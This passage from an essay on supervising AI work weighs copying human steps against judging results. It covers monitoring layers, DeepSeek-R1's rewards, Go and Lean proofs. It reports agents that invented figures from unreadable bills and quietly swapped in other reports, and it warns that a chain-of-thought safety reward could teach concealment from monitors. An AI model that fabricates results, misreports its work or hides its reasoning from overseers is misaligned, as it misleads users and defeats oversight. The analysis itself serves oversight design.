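As violations become rarer, a larger share of even a good judge's alarms are false. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 conversations are bad, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 20 are bad, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 27% are correct. The high agreement between people and the judge in Cao and colleagues' study was measured on agents that often broke rules. A company with a more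 obedient agent would need a more accurate judge, or people willing to sort through false alarms.

How soon a check must finish depends on its purpose. AgentPex takes about 139 seconds and costs about two cents to evaluate a finished conversation. That is fast enough to compare two models or find faulty instructions overnight, but too late to stop a wrong charge. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) treats the ability to intervene as part of the reason for monitoring.

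OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system built in layers for this reason. Probes first read a model's internal activity, then a model reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a human responds. The quick checks can cover a lot of activity, while the slower ones concentrate on cases that look suspicious.

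The quick check can be very simple for many presented steps. In the Gold member case, the customer's real status was already in the record when the agent wrote its note. A program could have compared the two and corrected the note before the transfer. A review the next day would have found the same mismatch, but by then the colleague might already have paid the compensation.

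## What is lost by copying human steps

An AI system that must follow steps people recognise can't use a better method that people haven't found, and it repeats whatever people do out of habit. The clearest measurements of these effects come from the board game Go, where researchers separately trained the same neural network design on human games and on games it played against itself.

### Predicting professionals and beating them

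AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go from nothing but the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes in a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move and a forecast v of the result. Training reduces

L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty that discourages very large weights. Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π(a) is the probability that the network should have given to move a.

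For the network trained on human games, π is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move, as in behavioural cloning. AlphaGo Zero takes π from a search that explores 1,600 continuations before each move. Early in a game, π(a) is the share of those continuations that begin with move a. Suppose a person plays A, but 1,200 of the search's 1,600 continuations begin with B because B wins more often. Training on the human game pushes the probability of A towards 1, while training on the search pushes the probability of B towards 0.75.

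Like a system trained to copy human steps, AlphaGo Zero has a target for every move. But its targets reflect how likely each move is to lead to a win, regardless of what a person would have played.

After three days, the network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within the first 24 hours. After 72 hours of training, it played AlphaGo Lee, the version that surprised Lee Sedol with move 37 in 2016, and won 100 games to 0.

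That score overstates how much is lost by learning from people, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older design. In separate tests, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the network that chose moves with the one that predicted results added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-written features of the board. It beat leading professionals 60–0, so starting from human play did not limit it to human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Starting from human games probably made AlphaGo Master weaker, though the hand-written features may account for part of the difference.

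AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of how people play Go. It found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It mastered ladders only late in training, although beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. It chose the same move as professionals about half the time without having seen a human game, which is good evidence that many of those moves help to win and aren't just custom.

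### Why Go suits learning from results

A program can measure the outcome of a Go game exactly by counting the score at the end and naming the winner. A strange move is therefore better if it leads to more wins.

AlphaGo Zero could also practice quickly, and its mistakes during practice harmed no one. It had the complete rules of Go, so it could simulate the consequences of any move, and it played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

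A Go player doesn't need the opponent's cooperation. In Diplomacy, where players depend on one another, the agent that learned without human data scored half as much as the best agents anchored to human play. Most office work is even less like Go, because its results are hard to score, its mistakes cost money and other people have to work with what the system produces.

### Reasoning without human examples

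DeepSeek tried a similar approach with a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that solutions written by people carry human biases, limit a model to human-like methods, and often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner needs to see. The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They rewarded it for right answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, and they used no process reward model.

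The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although the researchers had not taught it to go back over its work.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on web pages and e-books. The researchers acknowledge that this material included a large amount of written reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve greatly without further human demonstrations, but not that it could do so without having learned from any.

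R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the researchers went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on further examples, after removing mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code from them. The table shows the model's results at these stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

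| Stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the human-style examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| R1 after a larger set of examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

Training first on the human style produced a model that followed instructions much better but reasoned much worse. DeepSeek's researchers blame the drop in reasoning on the small number of examples. Later training more than made up the loss on AIME, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on the other olympiad and on the science questions. R1 was also trained in writing and general conversation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of readable reasoning.

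### A reward for staying in one language

One experiment comes closer to isolating that cost. During R1's training, the researchers added a language-consistency reward:

reward = (words in the target language) ÷ (all words in the chain of thought)

If the target language is English and 850 of 1,000 words are in English, the consistency reward is 0.85. The researchers added this number directly to the other rewards. Suppose a right answer gets 1. With the mixed reasoning above, its total is 1.85, while a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English gets 1, so consistency could not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

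When a smaller model with 7 billion parameters was trained without the reward, it mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, its results in mathematics were about the same, and its results in coding were slightly worse. This is only one small model, but the loss looks small in exchange for text that people can read.

Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, asked whether a model might do better if it could reason in any language, including code, and translate only at the end. They also noted that visible reasoning helps users trust and understand a model. A translation would preserve some of that benefit, but an overseer would have to rely on the translation being complete, and it would be hard to catch a model that left out an awkward passage.

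The language reward concerns the form of private reasoning and gives a model little reason to hide its intentions. DeepSeek's safety reward is more worrying because it scored the whole response for harmful content, including the reasoning, so it could teach a model to keep such content out of its chain of thought. The helpfulness reward avoided most of this pressure by scoring only the final summary.

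Later models support DeepSeek's choice of reinforcement learning for problems whose answers a program can check. They also show its limits, such as the invalid proofs that led DeepSeek to reward rigour in DeepSeekMath-V2. Readable language is also less of a guarantee than it was, because models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable way to check answers, DeepSeek itself still used data that people had annotated and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained for longer using a model that scored how helpful users would find a response, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

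### People and agents on the same jobs

A program can check only some parts of office work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and AI agents did the same 16 tasks. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, skills that the researchers traced to 287 American occupations. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and let them use any software. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different language models.

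The researchers recorded every action and screen. Software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related pieces and described the purpose of each. They then matched the steps of different workers:

| Workers compared | Steps that match |
|---|---|
| People without AI tools, with one another | 84.0% |
| People and agents | 83.0% |
| Agents and people who used programs, in finer steps | 34.9% |
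| Agents and people who didn't, in finer steps | 7.1% |

Agents' broad plans matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's, but agents carried them out differently. They wrote code in 93.8% of cases, even to design a logo or lay out slides, while people mostly used spreadsheets, drawing tools and other graphical programs. Whether an agent counts as faithful to the human process therefore depends on how finely an observer divides the work into steps.

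On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the language model. An agent forced to click through a spreadsheet as people do would lose much of this advantage. Editing 10,000 rows of data with code is also less error-prone than editing them by hand.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read figures from images of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another couldn't read the company reports the user had supplied and quietly fetched other versions from the web. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage such behaviour when it rewards a finished product and ignores the steps.

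Fabrication matters more than its frequency suggests, because it makes every result costly to trust. Suppose an agent charges $2.39 and succeeds half the time, and a person redoes each failure for $24.79. The agent saves money only if finding out whether it succeeded costs less than

0.5 × $24.79 − $2.39 = about $10

An obvious failure takes almost no effort to find, but to find invented figures, someone may have to reread all the bills, which is most of the original job.

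When the researchers gave an agent a description of how people had done this task, it looked at the bills one by one, extracted the figures and got the spreadsheet right. A similar description made little difference on a data task where the agent knew the procedure but got stuck finding the files. On that task, having a person find the files and the agent do the analysis was 68.7% faster than having the person work alone.

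So the study supports copying people's order of work where agents lack a sound method, and letting agents use code where they have one. It also shows the risk of supervising steps by their descriptions, because while the agent was inventing data, the description of its step still read like the user's instruction to extract data from the receipts. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the gap in quality is out of date, but a check based only on descriptions would have the same weakness today.

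### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics in 2026 offers the strongest case for ignoring how a system reached its result. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) explains that once the formal statement is right, the contents of the proof don't matter in theory, as long as a proof exists. In practice, he says, they can matter because people may have to adapt a proof when the software it describes changes, and a very complicated proof can overwhelm the checker.

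Lean still checks the process in one sense, since every step has to be valid. It doesn't check whether a step resembles anything a mathematician would write or whether anyone could follow it, because valid steps are enough to trust the theorem.

People still have to check what the theorem states. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such releases, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written code. One reason, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, is that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but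 a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have believed that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

The proof checker also needs to be checked, because AI agents are good at finding flaws in software. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on bugs that could have let false proofs through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the response: Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency, and users can run a proof through all of them. When nobody reads the steps of a proof, the safeguards have to cover the statement being proved and the checker instead.

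Even a perfect checker would not satisfy many mathematicians. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true statements will cut this process short. They add that years of training used to give people answers and also teach them to ask new questions.

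In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, including a classification whose proof fills thousands of pages. He thinks verified machine proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but notes that universities have rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, a proxy for understanding, since well before AI became good at producing papers.

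Nguyen is right about anyone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, such as an engineer using it to verify a program. For those who want to know why it is true, a proof that no one can follow is unfinished. The same division exists in the use of Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

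### Telling safeguards from habits

An organisation that hands a routine to an AI system has to decide which steps the system must keep. A step is just a habit if nothing would go wrong more often without it. If something would, but the measured result would show the problem before it did harm, the system can be free to choose its own method. If the result wouldn't show the problem in time, the step is a safeguard and the system should keep it.

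Take a clerk who pays a company's invoices:

| Step | What could go wrong without it | Would the payment record show it in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retype the invoice into the accounts software | A wrong figure, if the software misreads it | Yes, by comparison with the order | Habit |
| Visit the screens in a fixed order | Nothing | – | Habit |
| Phone the supplier on a known number if its bank details change | A fraudster receives the money | No, the payment looks normal | Safeguard |
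| Get a second person's approval for large payments | One dishonest or deceived person can pay a false invoice | No | Safeguard |

A person who retypes a figure also looks at it, and Wang and colleagues observed that working by hand on a screen gives people a chance to check as they go. Because that benefit comes from looking at the figure rather than typing it, a program that compares the figure with the order can provide it more reliably, and the retyping is unnecessary.

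An AI system can keep the step of second-person approval but lose the protection it provides. Suppose a clerk and an independent approver each miss a false invoice once in 100 times. Both will miss it only once in 10,000 times. If two copies of one model take over the two roles, they may miss the same false invoices, and the rate could stay close to one in 100 even though the records show two approvals for every payment.

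Training on results would not preserve the phone call. Suppose the system earns 1 for each invoice paid correctly and loses 0.01 for every minute it takes. Calls take two minutes each and apply to the 2% of invoices with new bank details, so they cost an average of 0.0004 per invoice. If they prevent two frauds in every 10,000 invoices, they gain only 0.0002. The system would learn to stop calling. In money, the calculation comes out very differently:

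| | Cost per invoice | Gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| In the training reward | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| In money, at $30 an hour and $40,000 a fraud | $0.02 | $8.00 |

The reward counts a $40,000 fraud the same as any other wrong payment. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered useful human moves because its outcome measure covered everything that mattered in the game. An invoice system trained on this reward would never rediscover the phone call, so its failure to do so wouldn't show that the call is useless.

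The designers could include the size of each loss in the reward, but they would have to know about every kind of loss in advance. For known safeguards, it is simpler to have the payment software block any payment that skips the step. A general pull towards human behaviour is less precise, because weakening it enough for the system to drop retyping also makes it easier for the system to drop the call.

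### Steps whose purpose nobody wrote down

The test depends on knowing what a step is for, and old routines often contain steps that no one can explain. Suppose the clerk holds the first payment to every new supplier until the following Thursday. This practice may have started because of a bank charge that disappeared years ago, or because someone noticed that colleagues tend to report a fake supplier within a few days.

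Dropping the delay and waiting to see what happens is a weak test. Suppose one new supplier in 1,000 is fake, the delay would expose every one of them, and the company adds 500 suppliers a year. A year without the delay would still have a 61% chance of passing without fraud, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.61. The company would need about 3,000 new suppliers, or six years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fraud, and by then almost everyone involved would consider the trial a success.

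The company can check its records for any payments that staff cancelled during past delays, since the reasons they gave may explain what the delay was for. It can also create fake suppliers and see whether anyone catches them with and without the delay, though this tests only for the kinds of fraud that someone has thought of. If the purpose remains unclear, the company can first drop the delay for small payments, where a mistake costs little.

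Wang and colleagues found that people often reread their instructions during long tasks, while agents did not. One explanation is that people forget, in which case an agent with access to the full instructions can skip this step. Another is that rereading helps people clarify ambiguous instructions before acting. The agents' mistakes give some support to the second explanation, since some came from false assumptions about the task, such as grouping data by date when nobody had asked for it.

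Some steps also benefit the people who do them. The medallists made this point about years of training, and it may apply to retyping as well. A clerk who has typed thousands of invoices knows roughly what each supplier charges, and may later approve large payments. If software takes over the typing, the company needs another way to teach its approvers what a normal invoice looks like.
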